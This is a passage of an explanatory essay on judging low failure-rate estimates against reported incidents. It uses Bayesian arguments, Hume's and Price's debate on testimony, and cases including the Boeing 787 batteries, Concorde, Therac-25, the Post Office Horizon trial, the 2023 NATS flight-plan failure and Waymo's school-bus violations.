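With one failure in 100,000 hours, the gamma estimate is 1.5 ÷ (5.001 × 10⁸), or about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The incident only triples this estimate, whereas it raised the two-hypothesis estimate to 10⁻⁵. The displays would have to fail about 5,000 times in those 100,000 hours for the gamma estimate to reach 10⁻⁵.

The gap arises because the priors differ in how much probability they give to rates far above the claim. The two-hypothesis prior gives 1% to a rate 10,000 times as high as the claim. The gamma prior gives about 0.16% to rates more than ten times its average and less than one in 10²² to rates more than a hundred times its average, so it almost rules out the analysis being badly wrong. The priors also start from different averages, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, but this doesn't explain the gap, because one incident also roughly triples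 the average of a gamma prior that starts at 10⁻⁷, to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The formula also shows when the gamma prior is reasonable. Using it means assuming that the estimate rests on 500 million hours of experience with half a failure. If the same displays had flown that long in similar aircraft, one early failure in a new fleet should change the estimate very little. But when the 10⁻⁹ comes from a calculation, that experience does not exist, and an analyst who picks the prior for convenience may not realise that she has assumed it.

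Kelly and colleagues found the same problem with a pump that fails to start once in 1,000 attempts on average. If it failed on 25 of the next 50 attempts, the equivalent standard prior would give a failure probability of only about 5%. They compared this prior with a mixture of two curves, which includes a 1% chance that the pump has deteriorated and now fails once in 100 attempts. After ten failures in 50 attempts, the standard prior gives about 2% and the mixture 5.75%. The mixture's estimate is closer to the observed 20% but still far below it, because the mixture allowed only for a pump ten times worse than average. A third prior gave much more probability to extreme values, and its estimate followed the data closely from the second failure onwards. The analyst must also supply five numbers for the mixture, which they consider a significant practical disadvantage.

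The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never giving a probability of exactly zero or one to anything except a logical truth or falsehood. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so Anna, the engineer who was certain of her rate, would keep it even after a hundred failures. Ben also broke the rule by allowing only for a perfect design or one particular flaw, although a different flaw with a different rate could have caused the failure.

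The gamma prior obeys Cromwell's rule, since it gives some probability to every range of possible rates. But it gives rates above 10⁻⁵ a probability of less than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. So an analyst who follows the rule can still leave far too little room for error. A one-in-a-million chance that the estimate is wrong is also small, but a few failures can raise it substantially. In the two-hypothesis calculation, one failure in 100,000 hours raises that chance to only 0.4%, but two failures in that time raise it to 97%.

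### Comparing the estimate with the exposure

A quick test is to multiply the estimate by the exposure, which gives the expected number of incidents. If that number is about one, a single incident is unsurprising. If it is far below one, either the incident was bad luck or the estimate is too low.

The result also limits how strong the evidence from a single incident can be. Exactly one incident is most likely when the failure rate makes the expected number one, and even then its probability is only 37%. So when the expected number under the estimate, n, is small, one incident can multiply the odds that the estimate is too low by at most about 0.37 ÷ n. The table applies this limit to someone who initially saw a 1% chance that the estimate was too low.

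| Estimate × exposure | Chance of at least one incident | Largest likelihood ratio in favour of a higher rate | Highest probability that the estimate is too low, after one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 37 | 27% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 370 | 79% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 3,700 | 97% |

For this person, one incident can make the estimate more likely wrong than right only if the expected number of incidents was below about 0.004. Someone who doubted the estimate more at the start could reach the same conclusion from a less surprising incident.

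The exposure has to include all use in which the failure could have happened and someone would have reported it. If the aircraft whose displays went dark had flown 5,000 hours, counting only those hours would make the incident look twenty times as surprising as counting the whole fleet's hours. The incident also has to be the kind of event the estimate covers.

According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's large commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. If a failure could occur on any of them at a true rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, it would happen about once every 13 years. A single case worldwide in a decade would therefore be no reason to doubt an estimate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

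### Allowing for many possible failures

The test also has to allow for other failures that would have been just as surprising. If each of the hundred catastrophic conditions assumed in certification occurs at its maximum allowed rate, one of them will happen about every ten million flight hours, or about eight times a year worldwide at 2025 traffic levels.

The actual record is better than that. Boeing counts six hull losses in 2025, meaning aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair, from all causes, including a collision with an army helicopter. The count leaves out Air India Flight 171, whose accident category was still undetermined, but even with that crash the total is below what the certification limits would allow from system failures alone. Aircraft systems as a group therefore seem to do better than their limits, although some catastrophic failures may have happened without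 destroying the aircraft. New kinds of aircraft have no such record yet. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the same limit of 10⁻⁹ to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

The effect of this correction depends on what the original 1% doubt covered. If it covered only the analysis of the displays, the other systems make no difference and the incident still raises the doubt to 97%. But the manufacturer may have meant a 1% chance of one serious mistake somewhere in a hundred analyses. The doubt about the displays was then only 0.01%, and the incident raises it to about 27%. The manufacturer can also reach 27% by considering failures of any kind, with a starting doubt of 1%, an expected number of failures of 0.01, and a likelihood ratio of 37. Reducing both the doubt and the likelihood ratio would correct for the other systems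 twice.

A second failure of the same kind is much harder to explain in this way. The chance that any one of the hundred conditions happens twice in 100,000 hours is about

100 × (10⁻⁴)² ÷ 2 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million.

### The Boeing 787 batteries

The Boeing 787 carried two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston, and a mechanic found flames at the connector of one battery. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. In both cases, battery cells had vented, meaning they had burst open and released their contents. Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). At the time of the two incidents, the whole fleet had flown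 less than 52,000 hours.

The expected number of ventings was therefore at most

52,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.0052.

This gives about a one in 190 chance of at least one venting. The chance of two or more is 1 − e⁻ⁿ(1 + n), which for small n is close to n² ÷ 2. Here it is about 1.35 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 74,000. If Boeing's prediction applied to each battery separately, the expected number of ventings would double, and the chance of two or more would still be only about one in 19,000.

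If someone began with a 1% doubt about the prediction, the Boston incident alone could have raised that doubt to about 42% at most. The second incident could have raised it to 99.5%.

The number of other things that could have failed explains the first incident better than the second. Boeing classed venting without fire as hazardous, with a required probability below 10⁻⁷. Suppose the 787 had a hundred hazardous failure conditions, each exactly at that limit. There was then about a 40% chance that at least one would have occurred by the time of the incidents, so a single venting would have been unremarkable. But the chance that the same condition would occur twice was only about one in 740.

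A gamma prior would have worked badly for Boeing here. With a shape of 0.5 and a mean of 10⁻⁷ per hour, it gives an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ after both incidents, or one venting every two million hours, even though the fleet had just had one every 26,000 hours.

Boeing's prediction came from the battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, which had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and knew of no failures among them. That may have been enough data. When a system has had no failures, the highest failure rate that fits the record with 95% confidence is about three divided by the exposure. Each 787 had 16 cells, so supporting Boeing's figure would have taken about 480 million cell-hours without a failure, which 14,000 cells running continuously reach in about four years. But the NTSB found no documented comparison of how industrial and aircraft cells are used, and the uses differ. For example,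 only the aircraft cells go through changes in altitude.

Accounts of the episode sometimes quote a much smaller number. *The Thousand Percent Solution* (2013), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, reports that Boeing expected at most one fire in about a billion flight hours and was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. The NTSB explains that one in a billion was the company's design limit for overcharging, the only cause of a battery fire that Boeing's analysis had identified. The observed rate of venting was nearly 400 times the prediction.

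The calculation did not include the risk of fire from a short circuit inside a cell. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit would make one cell vent smoke but would not spread to its neighbours. This assumption relied heavily on a single 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell of a pre-production battery and the other cells did not vent. The test battery was not electrically grounded as it would be on an aircraft, and it was not at its maximum operating temperature. When Japanese investigators later repeated the test on two grounded batteries, the overheating spread to other cells both times. In Boston it had spread to all eight cells of the battery. In the formula for a flawed argument, nearly all of the risk was in the second term.

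The estimate for the batteries was badly wrong, but it was one of many, and the rest of the aircraft could still have been safe. In 2014, after Boeing had redesigned the batteries and enclosed them in steel, a joint team from Boeing and the FAA concluded that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended level of safety, though Boeing was partly judging its own work.

### Concorde and the opposite error

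The supersonic airliner Concorde had flown passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident when one caught fire on take-off from Paris on 25 July 2000 and crashed, killing 113 people. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *'World's favorite airline' flys a little slower* that the aircraft had gone from being statistically the safest in the skies to one of the least safe. That one crash in about 83,000 flights gave Concorde a rate of 12.02 hull losses per million departures in Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002), about seven times the average of 1.72 for all jets.

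Concorde's perfect record before the crash was weak evidence of safety. An aircraft type with the average loss rate would have had an 87% chance of making 80,000 flights without a loss. With 95% confidence, the record ruled out only rates above about 37 losses per million flights, more than twenty times the average. The AirSafe Journal's *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (2000) points out that the world's Boeing 737s made more flights every ten days than Concorde had made in its history. Few people would consider the 737 remarkably safe because it had gone a month without a crash.

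The rate after the crash was almost as uninformative. One way to find the rates that fit a single event is to exclude any rate that gives less than a 2.5% chance of at least one event, or less than a 2.5% chance of at most one. This leaves expected numbers of events from 0.025 to 5.6, or about 0.3 to 67 hull losses per million departures over 83,000 flights. Concorde could have been anywhere from several times safer than the average jet to nearly forty times more dangerous. By the same reasoning as in the table above, the crash favoured a higher rate over the average one by at most about three to one.

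Different flight counts produced slightly different rates. The AirSafe Journal gave 12.5 fatal events per million flights. *Aircraft Safety Statistics*, a travel forum post in which SeoulMan (2000) reposted a Washington Post article, gave 11.64 hull losses. The difference is trivial compared with the width of the range. The article also reported 77 crashes for the 737, so one more would have raised that type's rate by only about 1%.

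The unit of exposure matters more. Boeing counts departures because accidents are more closely related to the number of flights than to the hours flown. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because it considers them a better measure of people's exposure to risk. A typical Concorde flight across the Atlantic took about three and a half hours, while the average jet flight in Boeing's data lasted about 1.6 hours, so Concorde's loss rate per hour flown was only a little over three times the average.

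Later records of other aircraft show how unstable such comparisons are. The Washington Post article listed five other types with no hull losses in 2000: the Airbus A330 and A340, and the Boeing 717, 777 and 737NG. By the end of 2025, only the 717 still had none. The MD-11, which then appeared to be the least safe subsonic jet in service, had a rate of 6.54 per million departures, based on five losses. It has had six more since, but its rate has fallen to 3.41 because it has flown so much more.

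The same caution applies to yearly totals. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* counts four fatal accidents in 2024 and three in 2025, and warns that a single year may not reflect the long-term trend. Even if the expected number were four in both years, the chance of three or fewer in 2025 would be 43%.

Britain and France still grounded Concorde, and the wide range of possible loss rates does not show that they were wrong. An official at the French aviation authority argued that an aircraft with so few flight hours calls for special vigilance after an accident. The statistics support him, since so few hours could not rule out a very high loss rate.

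The authorities also knew how the crash had happened. Debris from a burst tyre had punctured at least one fuel tank, and the leaking fuel had caught fire. The head of the British regulator said that a tyre burst alone should never cause the loss of a passenger aircraft. Tyre bursts were fairly common on Concorde take-offs, and IEEE's *burst and crash ground the concorde* describes earlier ones at airports in Washington and London, including a serious case in 1993. So although there had been only one crash, investigators could study many more tyre bursts to judge how often one might damage a fuel tank.

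## When a low rate is a reason to doubt the report

Nobody doubted that Concorde had crashed. When the airliner's displays go dark, the manufacturer may at first have only the crew's word for it.

To weigh the crew's report against a low failure rate, the manufacturer can multiply odds, as in the light bulb example:

odds that the event happened = prior odds × (probability of the report if it happened ÷ probability of the same report if it did not).

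Suppose a failure happens on one flight in a million, crews always report it when it does, and they also report it by mistake on one flight in 10,000. In a million flights, crews will make about one true report and 100 false ones. A report therefore raises the probability of a failure on that flight from one in a million to about 1%.

A second report that is equally reliable and independent of the first multiplies the odds by 10,000 again, to about 100 to 1, which is a 99% chance that the failure happened. But two pilots in the same cockpit are not independent, because whatever misled one could mislead the other. If the copilot would confirm one in ten of the captain's mistakes, her confirmation multiplies the odds by only ten, and the chance that the failure happened rises to just 9%. Flight-recorder data would be much better confirmation, since glare can't affect them.

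### Hume's argument against miracles

The best-known argument for disbelieving improbable reports comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748). Its steps are roughly these:

1. Experience is our only guide to matters of fact, and a wise person believes things as strongly as the evidence supports them.
2. We trust witnesses only because experience has shown that they are usually right. How far we should trust them depends on their number, their character, their manner and whether they have an interest in the matter.
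3. When a witness reports something unusual, our experience of witnesses counts in favour of the report and our experience of the world counts against it. Each weakens the other.
4. A miracle would violate a law of nature, and uniform experience supports those laws. The evidence against a miracle is therefore as strong as evidence from experience can be.
5. So testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous than the event.

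Hume thought no testimony had ever met this standard. In his view, no miracle had enough educated and honest witnesses with reputations to lose, and people enjoy tales of wonder too much to pass them on carefully. He compared such tales to village gossip, in which two young people of similar rank can't meet twice without the neighbours saying they will marry.

Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, interprets the last step as comparing two rates, so that we should believe a report only if that kind of testimony is wrong less often than the event happens. In his example, a genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it gives the wrong answer one time in 1,000 whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people took the test, about 999 people with the condition would test positive, along with 999,999 without it. Someone who tests positive therefore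 has a one in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the condition is. Millican credits Hume with seeing this mistake more than two centuries before psychologists identified it.

The rule can also lead a careful person to reject a true report. Hume thought an Indian prince who had never seen frost reasoned correctly in refusing to believe accounts of it. The minister and mathematician Richard Price, who replied to Hume in 1767, told a similar story about a king of Siam and blamed the king's disbelief on ignorance. The king's experience was uniform, but it all came from a warm climate. The record of the 787's battery cells had the same weakness, since it came from industrial use on the ground.

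### Why we believe lottery results

Price's main objection was that people rightly believe reports of improbable events all the time. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine unusual stories, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each event is rarer than a mistake by the newspaper, so under Hume's rule readers should reject all nine, although about six are true. Lotteries are an even clearer case, because any particular result is extremely improbable, yet people believe an ordinary report of it.

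Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), shows when Price is right. Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets, and a witness who misreports the winner one time in ten says that ticket 79 won. The chance that ticket 79 won and she reported it correctly is

1/1,000 × 0.9 = 0.0009.

For a false report of 79, another ticket has to win, she has to get it wrong, and she has to pick 79 from the 999 wrong numbers:

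999/1,000 × 0.1 × 1/999 = 0.0001.

The odds are 9 to 1 that the report is true, and adding tickets doesn't change them.

Now suppose she draws a ball from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones, and again gets the colour wrong one time in ten. She says the ball was white. The chance that she drew the white ball and reported it correctly is still 0.0009, but the chance that she drew a black ball and called it white is 999/1,000 × 0.1, or about 0.1, because white is the only wrong colour she can report for a black ball. Her report is probably false, and adding black balls would make it even less credible.

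| Tickets or balls | Chance that ticket 79 really won | Chance that the ball was really white |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.0009% |

Drawing ticket 79 and drawing the white ball are equally improbable, and the witness is equally fallible in both cases. But a false report of ticket 79 is less probable than a false report of the white ball, so her report of ticket 79 is more credible. If she had bet on ticket 79 and named it whenever she reported falsely, her report would be no more credible than the report of a white ball. Price knew about this exception. He would have believed at once that ticket 1,500 came first in a lottery but hesitated over ticket 1, which is just as likely to win but more tempting to invent.

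Millican defends Hume against many of Earman's criticisms but accepts that Hume's original rule fails in cases like the 1967 Grand National. The BBC reported that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. Even if one BBC report in 20 contained a mistake, hardly any of those mistakes would have produced that story. Millican's revised rule compares the probability of the event with the probability of that specific report if the event had not happened.

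The crew's report could resemble either example. If the airline's form has a box for "all displays failed" beside one for "display dimmed", someone could file a false report just by ticking the wrong box. But if the captain describes the order in which the displays failed and what brought them back, few mistakes would produce that account. Such detail is good evidence only if a mistaken crew would have been unlikely to supply it.

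### Independent witnesses and rival explanations

Earman also accuses Hume of treating uniform experience as complete proof of a law of nature. A miracle would then have a probability of zero, which Cromwell's rule forbids. Millican replies that Hume can't have meant zero, because he wrote of weaker proofs giving way to stronger ones. Price avoided the problem by arguing that if a die of unknown construction has shown the same face a million times in a row, it will probably, but not certainly, do so again. By the rule Earman derives from Bayes's work, the chance of a different face on the next throw is about one in a million.

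Enough independent witnesses can make an unlikely event probable if its initial probability is above zero. According to *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Price's basic point about probability was that Hume had underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. Earman shows that even unreliable witnesses can have this effect, as long as they are more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. Suppose each has a 60% chance of reporting it if it happened and a 50% chance if it didn't. Each report then multiplies the odds by only 1.2, but 76 independent reports would make a one-in-a-million event more likely than not.

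Earman nevertheless doesn't believe in alien abductions, and says that hundreds of millions of witnesses would not change his mind, though pieces of a flying saucer would. The witnesses' similar stories suggest to him that they have watched the same television programmes. Millican adds that the witnesses must not only be independent, but also be known to be independent by the person judging their reports.

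In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes explains why very surprising evidence can fail to persuade. In a published experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly. By chance she should have got about 7,420, give or take 77. If chance and telepathy were the only explanations, the data would make telepathy practically certain. But the experimenters could have kept poor records or left out her bad days, Mrs Stewart could have used a hidden mirror, or someone could have invented the results. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

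He put his prior for telepathy at about one in ten billion. If deception had a prior of only one in a million and explained the score equally well, it would still be 10,000 times as probable as telepathy. Few people would have thought much about hidden mirrors before the experiment, but the score ruled out luck and left deception as the leading explanation. A higher score would have strengthened that conclusion. Likewise, a maintenance log that shows every display failing 40 times in an hour suggests a fault in the log.

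Jaynes did not think such disbelief is always correct. Educated people in eighteenth-century France dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments for scientists to study. Jaynes had a similar experience when he and a colleague reported that a new method of analysing signals was orders of magnitude better than the old one. Other researchers at first thought it more likely that the two were charlatans than that the claim was true. They won the researchers over by giving away their programs, so that doubters could test the method on their own data.

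### The Therac-25 overdoses

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines.

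An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical locks to prevent such overdoses. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It included only computer failures caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise.

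The first known overdose was in Marietta, Georgia. A woman felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician the machine had burned her. The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver its electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers said it could not.

After a second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch. It modified the machines and wrote that its analysis showed an improvement in the hazard rate of "at least five orders of magnitude". In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital's staff considered a reaction to chemotherapy and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. AECL wrote to the hospital that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused the damage, gave two pages of technical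 reasons, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff had not believed the accelerator could be at fault after such a large improvement in safety.

In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, felt what seemed like an electric shock, and the machine displayed "Malfunction 54". AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message. One of them reportedly said that an overdose was impossible, and the company suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the machine gave another patient an overdose, and he died within three weeks. The first patient died five months after his accident.

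The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat what she had done. Leveson and Turner report that the overdose occurred when she corrected a treatment entry very quickly, as a practised typist would. AECL could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast the typing had to be. It then measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 rads the first Tyler patient should have received.

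The day of testing in March was therefore weak evidence that the machine was safe. If a test has a one in ten chance of triggering a real fault, a negative result reduces the odds of a fault by only about 10%.

There was some reason to doubt the first report, because the patient in Marietta had no visible marks at the time and skin reactions can have other causes. But it was a mistake to use AECL's failure rates to decide whether the reports were true, when the reports were evidence that those rates were wrong. AECL's analysis had left out software errors, so its rates could be reassuringly low even if a software error was causing overdoses.

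Suppose the analysis estimates that the machine gives an overdose, which always burns the patient, in one treatment in 100 billion, and that one treatment in a million is followed by a similar burn from some other cause. The chance that the machine caused a given burn is then only about one in 100,000. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the analysis missed a software fault that causes an overdose in one treatment in 10,000. This raises the overall estimate to about one overdose per million treatments, and the chance that the machine caused the burn to about 50%. A manufacturer that uses one in 100 billion as its prior will dismiss a report that deserves urgent attention.

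AECL also told the staff in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, although patients at four hospitals had suffered apparent overdoses by the end of March 1986. Earman proves that two independent reports of different improbable events can make it more likely that at least one happened, provided that each witness is minimally reliable and that one event would make the other more probable. A shared design fault connects overdoses in this way, but the hospitals could not draw the inference because each thought its case was the only one.

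Rejecting reports can also make later estimates look better. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes a fault-tree analysis in which AECL assumed a software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and justified it by the software's past performance. A record of past performance leaves out every failure the company blamed on something else.

### The Horizon trial

A similar argument came before the High Court in London in 2019. British post offices kept their accounts on a computer system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible, and it prosecuted some subpostmasters. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 subpostmasters sued, and one of the trials examined whether errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls.

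The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, used statistics to argue that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. In its simplest form, his argument started from about three million monthly branch accounts since 2000. One known bug had affected 16 branches, so the chance that it had affected any particular monthly account was about one in 190,000.

That figure might be a reasonable prior for an account chosen at random, but the claimants had already reported unexplained shortfalls. For them, the likelihood of a bug should be compared with that of other causes of such shortfalls, which are also rare. If, for example, subpostmasters stole money and blamed the software in one in a million accounts, this one bug would be about five times as likely an explanation as theft. The count of 16 was also only a minimum. A branch was not counted if the Post Office wrongly blamed its subpostmaster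 for a shortfall caused by the bug, and the calculation left out bugs that nobody had found.

Mr Justice Fraser rejected Worden's statistical analysis because he found its assumptions unsupportable. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) concluded that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects, and that the Post Office's denials ignored what had happened. It compared those denials to maintaining that the earth is flat. The judgment did not decide that a bug had caused each claimant's loss, but it ruled out the argument that bugs were too rare to consider.

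Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who were the claimants' barristers, say in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the main lesson is to put forward a realistic case with carefully considered evidence. Jeremy Dawson, who spent much of his career using computers to prove that software is correct, separately criticises Worden's statistics in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*.

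### When doubt is reasonable

A low rate is a fair reason to doubt a report if evidence independent of the disputed analysis supports the rate. In Millican's example, doctors could establish how rare the genetic condition is from other evidence, and one disputed test would hardly affect the figure. For the airliner, the service record of similar displays could provide similar support. The manufacturer's calculation could not, because the crew's report is evidence against that calculation.

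How much to doubt a report also depends on how common false reports are known to be. The 1% result at the start of this section was based on one false report per 10,000 flights. If crews made that mistake only once in ten million flights, a single report would be about 91% likely to be true. The manufacturer should estimate the false report rate by checking past reports of the same kind, and it can't count a report as false merely because the failure seemed impossible. People who automatically scan AI transcripts for rare misbehaviour also need to know how often their scans raise false alarms.

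Even then, somebody has to investigate, because a report that is 99% likely to be false has still raised the probability of the event from one in a million to one in 100. At these rates, investigators would have to check about 100 flight recorders to find one real failure, which is worth doing if the failure could bring down an airliner. Nobody can look into everything, though, and Hume asked whether a sensible man runs after every silly tale of witches and fairies. An investigation has to be capable of finding the fault, which a day of tests at the wrong typing speed was not. If it finds nothing, the manufacturer should keep the report on file and tell other operators about it, so that they can recognise a second case.

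## Chance failure or design flaw: which events an estimate covers

Suppose the flight recorder confirms that the airliner's displays went dark. If investigators find that a power supply wore out, the airline can replace it, and similar parts will keep failing at about the same rate as before. But if they find that the display software crashes whenever it receives a certain faulty navigation signal, replacement displays with the same software will crash too, and so will the displays on every other aircraft that runs the software and receives the signal.

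The worn power supply is a random failure, one that comes from wear or chance and recurs at a roughly steady rate. The software crash is a systematic failure, which comes from a flaw in design, software or training and recurs whenever the triggering conditions do. A figure such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, calculated from the failure rates of parts, may cover only random failures. The software crash still counts against that figure if people have been reading it as the chance that the displays will go dark for any reason.

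Random failures have causes too, and they can overlap with systematic ones. A light bulb from a faulty batch fails because of a systematic flaw in the factory, although nobody can say when it will blow. Software doesn't wear out, and an ordinary program does the same thing every time it gets the same input in the same state, so nearly all of its failures are systematic. They can still look random because nobody knows which inputs will arrive when. Some programs, including the language models behind chatbots, also select outputs at random, so a flaw may show up on only some runs of the same input.

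### One flight plan in 15 million

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that processes flight plans for British air traffic controllers shut down. NATS, the company that runs the service, had to enter plans by hand, which cut its capacity from about 800 plans an hour to 60. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, according to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an outside panel wrote for Britain's aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. Press reports, including one in Tech Monitor, called the failure a "one in 15 million" event. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since September 2018, and NATS says the system had caused no delays before that day.

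The plan that caused the trouble was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints to it, as it routinely does. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, treated the data as corrupt, and shut down to avoid misleading controllers.

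The backup computer then received the same plan and shut down too, all within about 20 seconds. The two computers ran identical software, so this was a common-cause failure. For the next four hours, each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again.

The software was certain to fail on that flight plan. NATS found that a plan had to have six particular attributes to trigger the fault. So the figure of one in 15 million describes at most how often such a plan arrives, not how reliably the software handled it. That frequency depends on the routes airlines fly and could change if an airline started a new route.

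One in 15 million is also a poor estimate of how often a plan that triggers the failure arrives. A single event in 15 million plans fits any rate from about one in 600 million to one in 2.7 million, by the method used earlier for Concorde's crash. The count also mixes two versions of the software. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version and found that it would have set the plan aside for manual handling and kept running. A 2021 rewrite had left out the check that made this possible. Plans that the older version handled are therefore not evidence of how often the newer one would fail. If half of the 15 million came after the rewrite, for example, the observed rate for the vulnerable version would be one in 7.5 million.

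Even the original figure of one failure in 15 million plans is less reassuring than it sounds. The system handled about three million plans a year, so a failure would shut it down about every five years.

NATS and the software's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that they could not reasonably have foreseen this combination of circumstances. That may be true of the exact combination, but more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint, and NATS's own design document required the software to handle duplicates. The programmers missed that requirement, and the tests didn't reveal the omission.

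### The reference-class problem

A reference class is the set of cases used to calculate a rate. The 2023 fault had a rate of about one in 15 million among all flight plans and 100% among plans with the six attributes. Both figures are correct. A manager deciding how many staff to keep for emergencies needs the rate among all plans, along with rates for other faults. If an engineer is about to reconnect the system with the same plan still in the queue, the relevant rate is the one for plans with the six attributes.

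Any single case belongs to many classes with different rates, and choosing among them is called the reference-class problem. A narrow class usually resembles the case more closely, but it contains less data. The rate in a broad class is an average:

average rate = sum over conditions of (share of use in that condition × failure rate in that condition).

A dangerous condition that makes up a small share of use barely affects the average risk. Suppose a self-driving taxi meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles and illegally passes one in 50. That is one violation per 500,000 miles, which sounds rare, but a child stepping off the bus faces a 2% chance that an approaching taxi won't stop.

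Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis in several American cities, had a problem of this kind. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Michigan Public (2025) reported in early December that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported 20 on 6 January, and Education Week (2026) reported 23 later that month. Cameras on the buses recorded these violations, so there could have been others that the cameras missed.

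Waymo said a software fault had contributed to the incidents. Its cars might slow down or stop for a bus at first, but then drive on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated the software on 17 November, said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, and declined to suspend service around schools. In December it filed a recall, which took the form of a software update for 3,067 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer later pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

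School Bus Fleet reports that five of the first 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo told the district that certain updates were in place. The NTSB, which opened an investigation in January, lists incidents on 12 and 14 January, after both the November update and the recall. The count rose by only four between early December and late January, but those weeks included the school holidays, so the small rise doesn't show how much the updates helped. The safety researcher Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the issue.

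Waymo could still be right that its cars do better than human drivers. School Bus Fleet reports that in one January incident, six vehicles in all passed the same stopped bus. Testing Waymo's claim would require the number of violations per stopped bus for both its cars and human drivers on the same streets. Waymo's 23 violations in Austin would be a rate of 2.3% if its cars had met 1,000 stopped buses there, but 0.023% if they had met 100,000.

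Waymo also publishes crash statistics, and it said it was proud of its safety record when it announced the recall. Those statistics don't show how often its cars commit violations around stopped school buses. None of the 23 violations led to a crash, so none would appear in the statistics, and most of the miles covered are nowhere near a stopped bus. A city deciding whether to allow self-driving taxis at all should give the crash record a lot of weight, but a school district deciding whether to ask for a pause when children are arriving and leaving needs the rate of violations around stopped buses.

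Shared software also makes each violation more informative than one by a human driver. One person ignoring a school bus is little evidence about the next driver, but if a Waymo car does so because of its software, any other car running the same version would probably do the same in the same situation.

### How nuclear estimates survived Fukushima

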